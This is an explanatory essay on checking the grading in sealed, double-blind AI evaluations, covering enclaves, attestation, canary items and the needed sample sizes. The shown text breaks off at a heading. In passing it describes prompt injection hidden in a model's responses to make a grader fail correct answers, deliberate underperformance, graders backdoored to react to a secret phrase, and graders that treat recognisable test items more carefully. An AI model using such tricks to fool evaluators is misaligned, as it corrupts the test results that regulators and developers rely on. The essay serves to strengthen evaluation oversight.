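# Checking that secret AI test answers were graded correctly without revealing them

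## What a sealed evaluation proves and what it leaves unproved about grading

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator puts questions to a model, grades the responses and reports a score. Governments, independent institutes and developers use these scores to judge what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. The evaluator often wants to keep the questions private, because a developer that has them can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the questions before. The developer often wants to keep the model's weights private, because anyone who has these numbers, which training produces, could run a copy of the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, historically, either the evaluator had to hand over the questions or the developer had to hand over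 the weights.

A sealed evaluation avoids that choice. Both secrets go into a protected part of a computer that neither side can look into, the test runs there, and only a score comes out. But the score is a count of grading decisions, and neither side can read the graded answers to see whether those decisions were right. Four checks can still work. The parties can plant items whose correct verdict both know, run the same grader on a shared public set, release figures on how often two graders agreed, or have a neutral reviewer regrade secret items chosen at random.

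A few grading mistakes can change the outcome of a test, as a running example shows. Suppose a test of some dangerous skill has 1,000 secret items, each made up of a question and its answer key or scoring rubric. The parties have agreed that a model breaches the limit if it answers 600 or more items correctly. The released score is 580, so the model appears to be within the limit. But graders can mark a correct response wrong (a false fail) or a wrong response correct (a false pass), so the true number of correct responses is 580 plus the false fails minus the false passes. If the 420 failed items include 20 false fails and there are no false passes, the true number is 600 and the model has breached the limit. Twenty wrong verdicts in 1,000 is a grading error rate (written e from here on) of 2%.

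### One item, from loading to score

The protected part of the computer is an enclave, a hardware-isolated region whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protection works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who opened the machine and copied the enclave's memory would get only encrypted data.

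Before either side sends anything to the enclave, it asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that a particular program is running there. As each layer of software loads, the chip takes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs the result. Each side compares these hashes with the ones it expects, which it can work out by rebuilding the software from public source code. Each side also supplies a fresh random number that the attestation has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

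Once both sides are satisfied, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the items, each over an encrypted channel. The model then answers a question, and the transcript records the question, the full response and any intermediate steps the model took. The grader, a program that is often a language model, reads the transcript and the key and returns a verdict, here pass or fail.

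| Stage | What happens in the enclave | What the developer can read | What the evaluator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Weights, items and grader arrive | Its own weights and the code shown to it | Its own items and the code shown to it |
| Response | The model answers the question | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grading | The grader reads transcript and key and returns a verdict | Nothing | Nothing |
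| Release | The program adds up the verdicts | The score, if the agreement provides for it | The score, if the agreement provides for it |

The evaluator knows the question but never sees the model's response, and the developer, who holds the model, sees neither. After the enclave releases the score, it shuts down and the transcript is lost, unless the parties arranged beforehand to keep an encrypted copy. Without that copy, neither side can recheck the grading later, so the parties have to design any check on it before the run.

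### What attestation covers

In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), the enclave runs the audit code against the model on the audit dataset and produces a single aggregated result. A signed attestation binds that result to the hashes of the model, code and dataset, and the enclave publishes the attestation to a public log. If anyone later swaps the model, drops questions or alters the result, the hashes will not match.

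These guarantees are valuable, but none of them concerns whether a verdict was right. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes this point about a similar case, in which a funding agency scores research proposals with a language model inside an enclave. Attestation certifies that the correct model processed the unmodified input with the correct version of the rubric, and that nobody changed the output. It "does not certify that the model made a good decision", which Bicakci leaves to separate validation, such as model audits, bias analyses and panels of human reviewers.

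Schnabl and colleagues used their prototype to run 500 prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on a compressed version of the Llama 3.1 model in an enclave. Multiple-choice tests should be the easiest kind to grade, but the score depended on how the audit treated responses from which the program could not extract an answer. The model scored 51.4% with those responses included and 57.4% without them. Either score could carry a valid attestation, because the choice between them is a grading rule written into the audit code. The gap is 6 percentage points, while in the running example 2 points separate a pass from a breach.

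If the same attested grader handles every item, a wrong verdict can't be explained by someone interfering with the grader partway through or using a stricter version for some items than for others. The error must come from a weakness in the grader or from something in its input.

Weak graders are common. A language model may misread a long technical answer or give credit for a confident tone. Its verdicts may also vary by chance, since language models commonly choose their words with some randomness. Schnabl and colleagues ran their compressed model on three machine configurations and recorded MMLU scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the smaller differences between these runs to random sampling. That variation was in the model under test, but a grader built the same way could vary too.

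The input has two authors, and each of them has a stake in the score. The evaluator writes the key or rubric. An error in it, honest or otherwise, produces wrong verdicts from a grader that is working exactly as designed, and the developer cannot see the key to object. Attestation does fix the key in place, since its hash is part of the record, but a wrong key with a valid hash is still wrong. The response comes from the developer's model, and it may contain text that acts on the grader. Bicakci treats this danger, known as prompt injection, at length for grant applications: an applicant can hide instructions to the scoring model in white text, in a document's metadata or in invisible characters. His design screens each document before scoring and records anything suspicious for the auditor to see, though he regards the problem as an open-ended one. In a dangerous-skill test the developer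 gains from false fails, so the equivalent attack is a correct response that carries an instruction to grade it as wrong. (A model that deliberately gives wrong answers poses a different problem, since the grader is right to fail them.)

A sealed evaluation proves even less when one side hides part of its code. Trask and colleagues allow this because evaluation methods, like a model's inner workings, can be trade secrets. They restrict the hidden code to an allow-list of approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The developer can then be confident that the evaluator's hidden code will not leak the weights, but not that it grades well. A pass mark set too high or a reversed comparison uses only ordinary arithmetic, so any allow-list would permit it.

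All of this assumes that the enclave is secure. Trask and colleagues say the scheme still requires trust, because a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer acting together could defeat it, as could a leak of the secrets in the chip. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so users have to take the manufacturer's word for them. If the enclave fails, the parties can't be sure which program ran, let alone whether it graded correctly.

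### How the pilots graded responses

Organisations have begun to run such evaluations, but grading has so far been a side issue in their reports. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against made-up versions of both, and the two organisations reviewed and approved all the code without seeing the data. Only the researcher who started the run received the result. The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. The team concentrated on getting the model to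 produce output in the enclave, and the paper describes no grader.

The two pilots that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on secret prompts. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the consortium MLCommons. These came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

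Trask and colleagues devote one sentence to the grading, reporting that AVERI, the evaluator, encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs and that its staff evaluated the outputs. AVERI's staff therefore read the responses themselves, whereas in the general design in the same technical report, the evaluator receives only aggregate figures. AVERI could check any verdict it doubted, but Google DeepMind, the developer, could not read the responses and would have had to take AVERI's grading on trust.

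Trask and colleagues do not report any scores, what instructions the staff followed, how many people graded each response or how often the graders agreed. They do not describe the grading for the Singapore run at all, and the announcements by Isaac and colleagues and by OpenMined do not supply these details either. The omissions are understandable because the pilots were demonstrations of the sealing, but the pilots therefore offer no evidence about the accuracy of grading under seal.

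Human grading was also a departure for AILuminate, which usually relies on automatic evaluators. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists insufficient coverage by such evaluators as a known challenge in many African contexts and languages. MLCommons also acknowledges that automatic evaluation of subjective criteria introduces noise. Human graders can avoid that particular noise, but only where one side may see the transcripts, and they become expensive when a test has thousands of items. If neither side may see the transcripts, the evaluation needs a grader inside the enclave, and the results will include any noise that grader introduces.

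Even the guarantee about which program ran was weaker in the 2026 pilot than in the design. The engineers could not rewrite all of Gemini's code with open components, so part of it was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues list these points as future work.

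### Where a formula can settle correctness

Research on secure exam protocols formally defines the missing property, marking correctness. Under this definition, an exam includes a function that takes a question and an answer and returns the right mark. Marking is correct if every mark the examiners award equals the function's output. It is verifiable if a test on the exam's records succeeds exactly when the marks are correct, so that a candidate or an outside auditor can run the test without having to trust the examiners. This requires a function that somebody can compute in practice, and either records or some proof about them on which to run the test.

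For some problems cryptography supplies both. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *P4Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. They publish the benchmark's problems and keep the answers private. A model provider submits a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer. The problems are of two kinds:

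- Boolean satisfiability asks for a way of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", setting A and C to true works whatever B is, and checking this means substituting the values into the formula.
- The discrete logarithm problem asks for an exponent. Which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17? The answer is 4, because 3 to the fourth power is 81, and 81 is four times 17 plus 13. With very large numbers the exponent is extremely hard to find, but checking a proposed one remains quick.

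In both cases, a short calculation decides whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues write it as a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic steps that the proof system can handle, and report that making and verifying the proofs remains practical. This rules out false passes and false fails, because a valid proof exists only for an answer that satisfies the formula. But the proof does not by itself show that the model found the answer without help from ordinary solving software. Something else, such as an attested run, would have to establish that. The method also hides the answers while leaving the questions public, whereas in a sealed evaluation the evaluator most wants to hide the questions.

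Most answers to safety evaluators' questions can't be graded by a short series of arithmetic steps. Suppose a rubric passes any response that "identifies the step at which the procedure would fail and gives a workable correction". Many differently worded responses could deserve the pass, and many others could fall just short. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the subject and some judgment about what counts as workable, and two competent experts may disagree.

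Putting the grader itself into the circuit would allow a zero-knowledge proof that it returned "pass", but Bicakci considers such proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Even if they were faster, they would show only that a particular grader gave a particular verdict, which attestation already shows with far less computation. Multiple-choice items are an intermediate case, because matching a letter against a key is a formula, but only people can establish that the key is right.

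### How many checks are enough

Where no formula exists, the remaining option is to test the grader on a sample of items. Someone determines the correct verdict for each item without using the grader, then compares it with the grader's verdict.

Suppose the grader is wrong on a share e of the items, and someone checks k of them, chosen independently and at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − e of landing on a correctly graded item, so the probability that all k checks find no errors is (1 − e)^k. With the 2% error rate of the running example, 50 checks would find no errors 36% of the time.

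The same formula can be used to bound the error rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − e)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives approximately 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If k checks turn up no error, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that e is below about 3/k, meaning that a grader with a higher error rate would have produced a clean result less than one time in twenty.

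| Clean checks (k) | Chance of missing a 2% error rate | Upper bound on e (about 3/k) | Wrong verdicts still possible in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 10% | 100 |
| 50 | 36% | 6% | 60 |
| 100 | 13% | 3% | 30 |
| 150 | 5% | 2% | 20 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% | 10 |

The parties therefore need about 150 clean checks before they can be reasonably sure that a score of 580 means there was no breach. All 150 must be clean, because a single error raises the upper bound to roughly 3%, or 31 items, which makes a breach possible again. The rule is cautious in one respect, since e counts errors in both directions and only an excess of false fails over false passes can push the true number up to 600. A grader with 30 of each would have an error rate of 6% and still produce the right total.

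The calculation assumes that the verdicts used for comparison are correct and that the checked items are a random sample of the items in question. Without correct verdicts, the check measures only agreement between two sources that may share a mistake. A bound obtained from planted or public items applies to the secret ones only if the grader errs on both at the same rate.

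## Planting items whose correct verdict both sides know

The parties can make their own checkable sample by mixing canary items in with the secret ones. A canary item is a planted item whose correct verdict both sides know. The enclave grades everything together, leaves the canaries out of the score and releases the verdicts on them separately. If the grader fails a canary that deserved a pass, both sides see the mistake without opening a single secret item. (Researchers also use "canary" for a marker string that helps to detect leaked test data, which is a different thing.)

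### Two ways to build a canary

Even when both sides know the answer to a question, they cannot know the correct verdict in advance, because it depends on how the tested model responds.

One solution is to write the response beforehand. The canary is then a question, an answer key and a finished response, and it goes straight to the grader, so the model never sees it. Both sides read all three parts before the run and agree on the verdict. The alternative is to give the model an ordinary question inside the enclave and show both sides that one transcript afterwards. They then decide what the verdict should have been and compare it with the grader's.

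Prewritten responses let the parties choose what to test, such as a correct answer in unusual notation, an answer with one wrong step, or a correct answer with a hidden instruction to fail it. The parties also settle any dispute about the correct verdict before they know what the grader returned. But a prewritten response only imitates what the model would write, and it leaves every step between the model and the grader untested. Those steps can matter, as answer extraction did in the MMLU test by Schnabl and colleagues.

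An opened transcript does cover those steps, and it contains the model's real output, but the parties can't control the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the model answers 58% of the questions correctly, about 35 of 60 opened canaries can reveal a false fail and 25 can reveal a false pass. If the model is very weak at the skill, almost none can reveal a false fail. The two sides must also agree on verdicts while each knows which verdict would suit it. Opening transcripts also reveals more, since the evaluator reads genuine responses and the developer learns genuine questions.

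The two designs can be combined. Once the developer has seen a canary question, it can run its model on it outside the enclave, and the parties can use the output as the prewritten response. The evaluator would want to pick at random from several such responses, so that the developer could not offer only ones that are easy to grade.

In either design, the parties should fix the grader's hash before they write the canaries. Otherwise, whoever supplies the grader could adjust it until it graded every canary correctly. Neither design can test the answer keys of the secret items, because each canary has its own key, which both sides have read.

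### Ringers, sentinels and seeded exam scripts

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), by Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov, describes an early version of this idea for projects that distribute computing work to strangers' machines, some of whose owners may claim credit for work they did not do. In the basic scheme, the supervisor secretly picks a few inputs from a participant's share, computes the results and sends the participant those results, called ringers, without the inputs. The participant has to report which inputs produce them. Because the function is hard to run backwards, the participant can be sure of finding every ringer only by working through the whole share.

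*Sentinels and Twins* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2023) generalises this to any task that divides into separate jobs. A sentinel is a planted job whose result the client already knows, so a wrong result exposes a worker who skipped it. The model assumes that a worker who does a job always gets it right, so the scheme detects skipped work but not bad methods. If a worker runs a program for finding snow leopards in photographs and the program misses a leopard, the scheme still counts the result as correct. In a sealed evaluation, attestation already shows that the grader ran, and the doubt is about whether it judges well.

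Exam boards use planted items for that second purpose. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, explains that senior examiners select responses before live marking begins and give each a "definitive" mark. The boards insert these seed items into each examiner's allocation, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiner generally does not know when they will appear. The examiner marks them blind, and the board compares the examiner's marks with the definitive ones.

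Seeding has revealed how far competent markers can differ. Dickens reports in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that nearly half of English literature pupils in the 2016 study did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper, because of inconsistent marking and the design of the tests. Senior examiners may agree a definitive mark in consultation or set it alone, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*. Some of the gap may arise because another expert might reasonably have chosen a different definitive mark in an essay subject. Sealed evaluations with open-ended rubrics would face the same difficulty.

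Exam boards use real student responses as seeds, as the government guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works* describes, so the seeds look like the other responses being marked. A sealed evaluation lacks this advantage because nobody can look through the answers to choose typical examples.

### The chance of catching skipped work

De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues calculate the chance that a worker escapes detection in two steps. Suppose a worker receives j jobs, of which s are sentinels, and skips o of them. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that exactly x of the skipped jobs are sentinels is

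C(s, x) × C(j − s, o − x) ÷ C(j, o).

The number of sentinels among the skipped jobs follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing a certain number of red balls from a bag without putting any back. With 10 jobs, 2 sentinels and 4 skipped jobs, the chance that no sentinel is skipped is 70/210 (33%). The chance that exactly one is skipped is 112/210 (53%), and the chance that both are skipped is 28/210 (13%).

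The second step accounts for guessing, since a worker who skips a job must still return a result, which may happen to be right. If g is the chance of guessing a sentinel's result, a worker who skips x sentinels escapes detection with probability g^x. The total chance of escape is the sum of each chance from the first step multiplied by its g^x. In the small example, if g is one half, this is 0.33 + 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.25, or about 63%, compared with 33% if guessing never worked.

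The first step also applies to grading if "skipped" is replaced with "judged wrongly". Suppose the enclave grades 1,060 transcripts, including 60 canaries, and gets 21 verdicts wrong. If a canary is as likely to be misjudged as a secret item, the chance that every canary is judged correctly is 29%. The simpler formula (1 − e)^k, with an error rate e of 2% and k = 60 canaries, gives 30%, so the parties can use it instead.

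### Dividing canaries between pass and fail

Guessing matters for graders too, even though an attested grader cannot deliberately skip work. A grading program may return a default verdict when a transcript is too long or when it cannot interpret the grading model's output. The grading model may also be biased towards one verdict in unclear cases. With only two possible verdicts, a default will often be right. If the tested model fails most items, a grader that always returned "fail" could be right 90% of the time.

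*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) records a case of such a fault. A language model judged a small model's answers to trivia questions, and a program then read the judge's written verdicts. The first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT, because the program searched the text for the word CORRECT, which is also part of the word INCORRECT. The researchers noticed the error because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers, which nobody could have done if the answers had been sealed. A single canary with an incorrect answer would have exposed the bug, but any number of canaries with correct answers would have missed it, because the grader would have passed them all.

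The same reasoning gives the best split between pass and fail canaries. Suppose the grader gives a default verdict for a share f of transcripts and judges the rest correctly. If the default is "fail", only canaries that deserve a pass can reveal the fault, and the chance that none does is (1 − f) raised to the number of pass canaries. If the default is "pass", the exponent is the number of fail canaries. With f at 10% and a total of 60 canaries, the chances of missing the fault are as follows.

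| Pass canaries | Fail canaries | Missed if default is "fail" | Missed if default is "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 53% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 4% | 4% |
| 35 | 25 | 3% | 7% |
| 54 | 6 | 0.3% | 53% |

If the parties do not know which way the grader leans, an even split gives the smallest worst case. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any number of possible results. When sentinels follow the same distribution as the real data, a lazy worker can guess the most common result. In one example with four possible results, that guess succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 25% when the client spreads sentinels evenly. Favouring the rarest result is no safer, since a worker may anticipate it.

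An even split is also easy to build. The grading experiments in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) use items from VerifyBench, a dataset that pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect response. Pairing canaries this way also prevents a grader from doing well on them by judging from the question alone.

The parties may have reasons to depart from an even split. *SLMJury* (2026) found that roughly 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small language models it tested as judges were wrong answers marked correct. That would favour more fail canaries if the aim were only to find errors. But the parties may care more about one kind of error, and in the running example only false fails can hide a breach.

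### How many canaries the running example needs

In the running example, 20 false fails among the 1,000 secret items, an error rate of 2%, are enough to conceal a breach. If the grader gets 60 out of 60 canaries right, the parties can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 5%, because a grader with a 5% error rate would get at least one wrong with probability 95%. For a grader with a 2% error rate, that probability is only 70%, and raising it to 95% takes 149 canaries. These probabilities assume that canaries resemble the secret items in difficulty and type.

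The typical rate in exam marking, where canaries make up 5% of everything the grader marks, would not be enough. There would be about 53 canaries, and they would catch a 2% error rate 66% of the time. With 149 canaries, the share rises to 13%.

The parties can use fewer canaries if they target the error that matters. If 600 responses are truly correct and the grader fails 20 of them, its error rate on correct responses is 3.3%. Catching that with 95% probability takes 89 pass canaries. A developer whose model scored exactly 600 would instead worry about false passes. If 20 of those passes were false, the grader would have passed 20 of 420 wrong responses, a rate of 4.8%, and catching that with the same probability would take 62 fail canaries. Protecting both sides therefore takes about 150 canaries again. These numbers assume that pass canaries resemble the model's correct responses and fail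 canaries resemble its wrong ones.

Requiring a perfect record can reject a grader that is accurate enough. A grader that is wrong on 1% of items would make about 10 mistakes in 1,000, too few to hide a breach at a score of 580, but it would get all 149 canaries right only 22% of the time. If the parties tolerated one mistake, they would need 236 canaries to keep the same protection against a 2% error rate, and they would still reject a grader with a 1% error rate about two times in three. Ruling out a poor grader takes far fewer canaries than confirming that a good one is accurate enough for a close result.

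### What graders do with planted errors

In several recent experiments, researchers gave language-model graders material with planted errors, and the graders often did far worse than the 2% in the running example. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave language-model judges records from two research papers and one piece of engineering software, with 553 seeded faults. A conventional program that checked fixed rules found every fault. One judge found 61.8% of them, and another that could use a calculator found 57.7%. Neither raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls, but 19 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%, so the experiment measures false passes much more precisely than false fails. Over five runs, the first judge gave the same verdict every time on 396 of 504 cases, and the judge with the calculator did so on only 259, so a grader that judges a canary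 correctly once may not do so again.

An average detection rate can hide large differences between types of error. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) planted five flaws in each of 23 structured research records, 115 in total. A language-model auditor that did not know about the flaws found all 23 claims that cited non-existent experiments, all 23 that went far beyond their evidence, and all 23 that promoted an approach the record marked as a dead end. But it found only 5 of the 23 experiments that supported no existing claim. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the auditor's procedure, which started from the claims and so did not lead it to experiments that no claim pointed to. The auditor's overall detection rate was 83%, but it could have been close to 100% or close to 20% with a different choice of flaws.

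Missing content is especially hard for graders to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The error was an omitted fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Given a single note, as a grader would be, the best of the designs that returned a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of sound notes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

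Fox and colleagues, who run their own judge commercially, got better results by changing the task. A system that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. A sealed evaluation may have an advantage, because its rubric can list the required points for the grader to look for. But if the rubric only says to check whether a response is complete, canaries with inserted mistakes will make the grader look much better than it is.

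A grader may also notice a flaw and not lower the score. Liu and colleagues' auditor labelled the promoted dead ends "critical" in 22 records, but gave each of those records a 3 or a 4 on the relevant five-point scale when the rubric called for a 1 or a 2. Their remedy is to calculate the score from the list of findings instead of letting the model choose it separately. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a similar problem in a system in commercial use, where a judge reviewed conversations between customers and a shopping agent. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 rounds, but none of the notes changed the outcome because the rule that decided whether a round passed did not use them.

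Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, shows that an error's effect on a grade can depend heavily on how the rubric penalises it. He made seven copies of a student-style data science project, planted one error in each, and had seven language models grade every copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95%. The copy with invented data averaged 14%, because six graders gave it zero and the seventh gave it full marks. The other six errors left the average between 90% and 95%, even when the project's main finding was wrong. The marking instructions awarded zero overall for invented data, while the other errors could lose points only on individual criteria, of which there were 26. In his main experiment, repeat gradings of the same work by the same grader differed by almost 4 points on average, so a drop of two or three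 points is hard to tell from noise. With a pass mark of 80%, all six of these copies would have passed on their average marks. The enclave should therefore report the final pass or fail on each canary, since a grader's comments may identify an error that did not lower the score.

### Making canaries resemble the secret items

All these detection rates apply only to the errors the researchers chose to plant. Software engineers have long tested their checking tools by seeding faults, and *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2014 finding by Just and colleagues that detecting seeded faults correlated with detecting real ones in the programs they studied. A correlation helps in choosing the better of two graders, but it does not give the error rate on the secret items, which the canary counts need.

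A mismatch between the canaries and the real responses can defeat the check completely. *SLMJury* reports that judges rejected correct mathematical solutions because of uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. Suppose that 200 of the model's 600 correct responses use an unconventional method, and the grader wrongly fails one in ten of them but makes no other mistakes. Those 20 false fails are enough to hide the breach. If all 149 canaries use textbook methods, the grader will mark every one correctly, however often the parties repeat the test. Adding 29 canaries with correct but unconventional responses would give a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

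The parties therefore need enough canaries of each type that matters, not just enough in total. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, tests language-model judges on 2,092 items divided equally among four types of planted error. In a sealed evaluation, only the evaluator knows which types the secret items contain, so the developer has to trust the evaluator's description of the mix.

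Difficulty is harder to match than type, because both sides have to agree on a canary's verdict. They will tend to drop any item on which their experts differ, and those are probably the items a grader is most likely to get wrong. Even apparently simple canaries can turn out to be unusable. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 55 of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still stated elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *EngTrace* (2025) guards against a related problem, judges that object to everything, by showing each judge both the altered step of an engineering solution and the original. It counts the error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step but not the original. Such precautions make the known verdicts more reliable, but they also make the canaries cleaner than the secret items.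 The error rate is then likely to be lower on the canaries than on the secret items, and 149 correct verdicts would give less than 95% confidence that the model stayed within the limit.

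## Whether the grader can tell planted items from real ones

The canary counts rely on the grader handling a planted item as it handles a secret one. If something about a canary makes the grader judge it more carefully, a correct verdict on it is weak evidence about the secret items. The scheme by De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues has the same condition, because a lazy worker who can spot the sentinels (their planted jobs) will do those jobs properly and skip others.

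Suppose the grader recognises a share r of the k canaries and grades all of those correctly. Only the other k(1 − r) can reveal its ordinary errors. If it makes those errors at rate e, the chance that it grades every canary correctly is about (1 − e) raised to the power k(1 − r). With 149 canaries and r at 80%, only about 30 can reveal errors, and the chance of catching a 2% error rate falls from 95% to about 45%.

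| Share recognised (r) | Canaries that count, out of 149 | Chance of catching a 2% error rate | Canaries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 95% | 149 |
| 20% | 119 | 91% | about 190 |
| 50% | 75 | 78% | about 300 |
| 80% | 30 | 45% | about 750 |
| 95% | 7 | 14% | about 3,000 |

This is a worst case, because extra care may not remove every error. If the grader still misjudged 1% of the canaries it recognised, the chance in the 80% row would be 83%. But the parties do not know r, so a clean result on 149 canaries could come from a good grader or from a poor one that recognises most of them.

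### How recognition can arise

"Recognition" here means only that something about an item changes how the grader treats it. The simplest form is a rule in the grading program that sends canaries to three graders and takes the majority verdict. Both sides would see such a rule if they could read all the code, but not if it were in hidden code. They also cannot rule out similar behavior in a language model's weights, since someone could have trained the model to respond to a particular phrase.

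Canaries can also give themselves away when nobody intends it:

- A few people writing canaries in a hurry may produce items that are shorter, more alike or narrower in topic than the secret ones.
- The canaries may have a one-line answer key where the secret items have a rubric with eight criteria.
- The canaries may sit together at the start of the batch. This matters if the grader reads several transcripts in one prompt or keeps a memory of earlier ones.
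- A person or a different model may have written the canary responses, which then do not sound like the tested model.

Differences in the rubrics can make the canaries a poor test even if the grader doesn't notice which items are planted. The evaluator writes the rubrics for the secret items and could include an instruction that the canary rubrics lack, such as to fail any response that departs from the key's wording. The grader would follow its instructions on both kinds of item, but the canaries would not test the extra instruction. Similarly, the developer's model could include hidden text addressed to the grader in its real responses, which the prewritten canary responses would lack.

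Developers have reported that language models answering test questions sometimes write that the situation looks like a test. A grader reads only test transcripts, so recognizing a test doesn't help it pick out the planted items. It would have to tell planted test items from real ones, a narrower task whose difficulty depends on how well the parties have matched the two.

### Recognition and tidiness

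If the canaries are tidier than the secret items, a grader can look more accurate than it is, even if it recognises none of the canaries. Suppose that, because of this difference alone, it misjudges 2% of the secret items but only 1% of the canaries. The 149 canaries would then expose it 78% of the time, the same as for a grader that recognises half of them. The canary verdicts alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

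The difference matters because each problem needs its own remedy. Removing a label or shuffling the order stops a grader from relying on those cues, but it doesn't fix canaries that are too easy. Making the canaries messier helps if they are too tidy, but a grader trained to respond to a secret phrase would still find the phrase.

The parties can test whether the grader recognizes planted items by having it grade the same material with and without the suspected cue. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, made a similar comparison by sending samples to 50 commercial laboratories both openly, as tests, and blind, as ordinary work. The parties can have the grader grade each of a set of public transcripts twice, once in the format planned for canaries and once in the format of the secret items. If the verdicts are more accurate in the canary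 format, the grader is responding to the format. If they are equally accurate, any remaining advantage on canaries must come from their content.

### What laboratories do when they know it is a test

Medical laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades through proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows. Laboratories usually know that these samples are tests. A working group's report for the CDC (2007), the US public health agency, recounts anecdotal reports of special treatment in the 1970s and 1980s. Some laboratories were said to analyse test samples several times and report the average, give them all to their most experienced analyst, or compare results with other laboratories before submitting them. Legislation in 1988 and the rules that followed prohibited these practices, and laboratories must now test such samples the same way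 as patients' samples. The samples are still easy to recognise, though, because they usually come in different containers and often need a flag in the computer system to avoid creating a patient record.

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory that normally analyses a sample once will hide its own variability if it averages several analyses for the test. A grading program that took a majority vote on canaries but a single verdict on secret items would likewise hide how much its single verdicts vary. A sealed evaluation has an advantage over a laboratory here, because attestation can show that open code applies the same steps to every transcript, whereas a regulator has to rely on inspections.

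Announced tests can make an industry look more accurate than it is. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests of drug-screening laboratories usually found accuracy of 90% to 95% among about 350 volunteer laboratories in one programme, and 94.9% among 465 in another. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in either programme. Those that enrolled knew they were being tested, so their everyday work may have been less accurate.

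Laboratories seem to do better on samples they can recognise as tests. Many that did acceptably on samples mailed to them as tests did poorly when identical samples arrived as if from patients. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a national study from 1977 in which false negatives and false positives were both more frequent on blind samples. These laboratories operated half a century ago, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate a modern grader's, but the results suggest that a grader's score on recognisable items may not be typical of its work.

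### How often analysts spotted disguised samples

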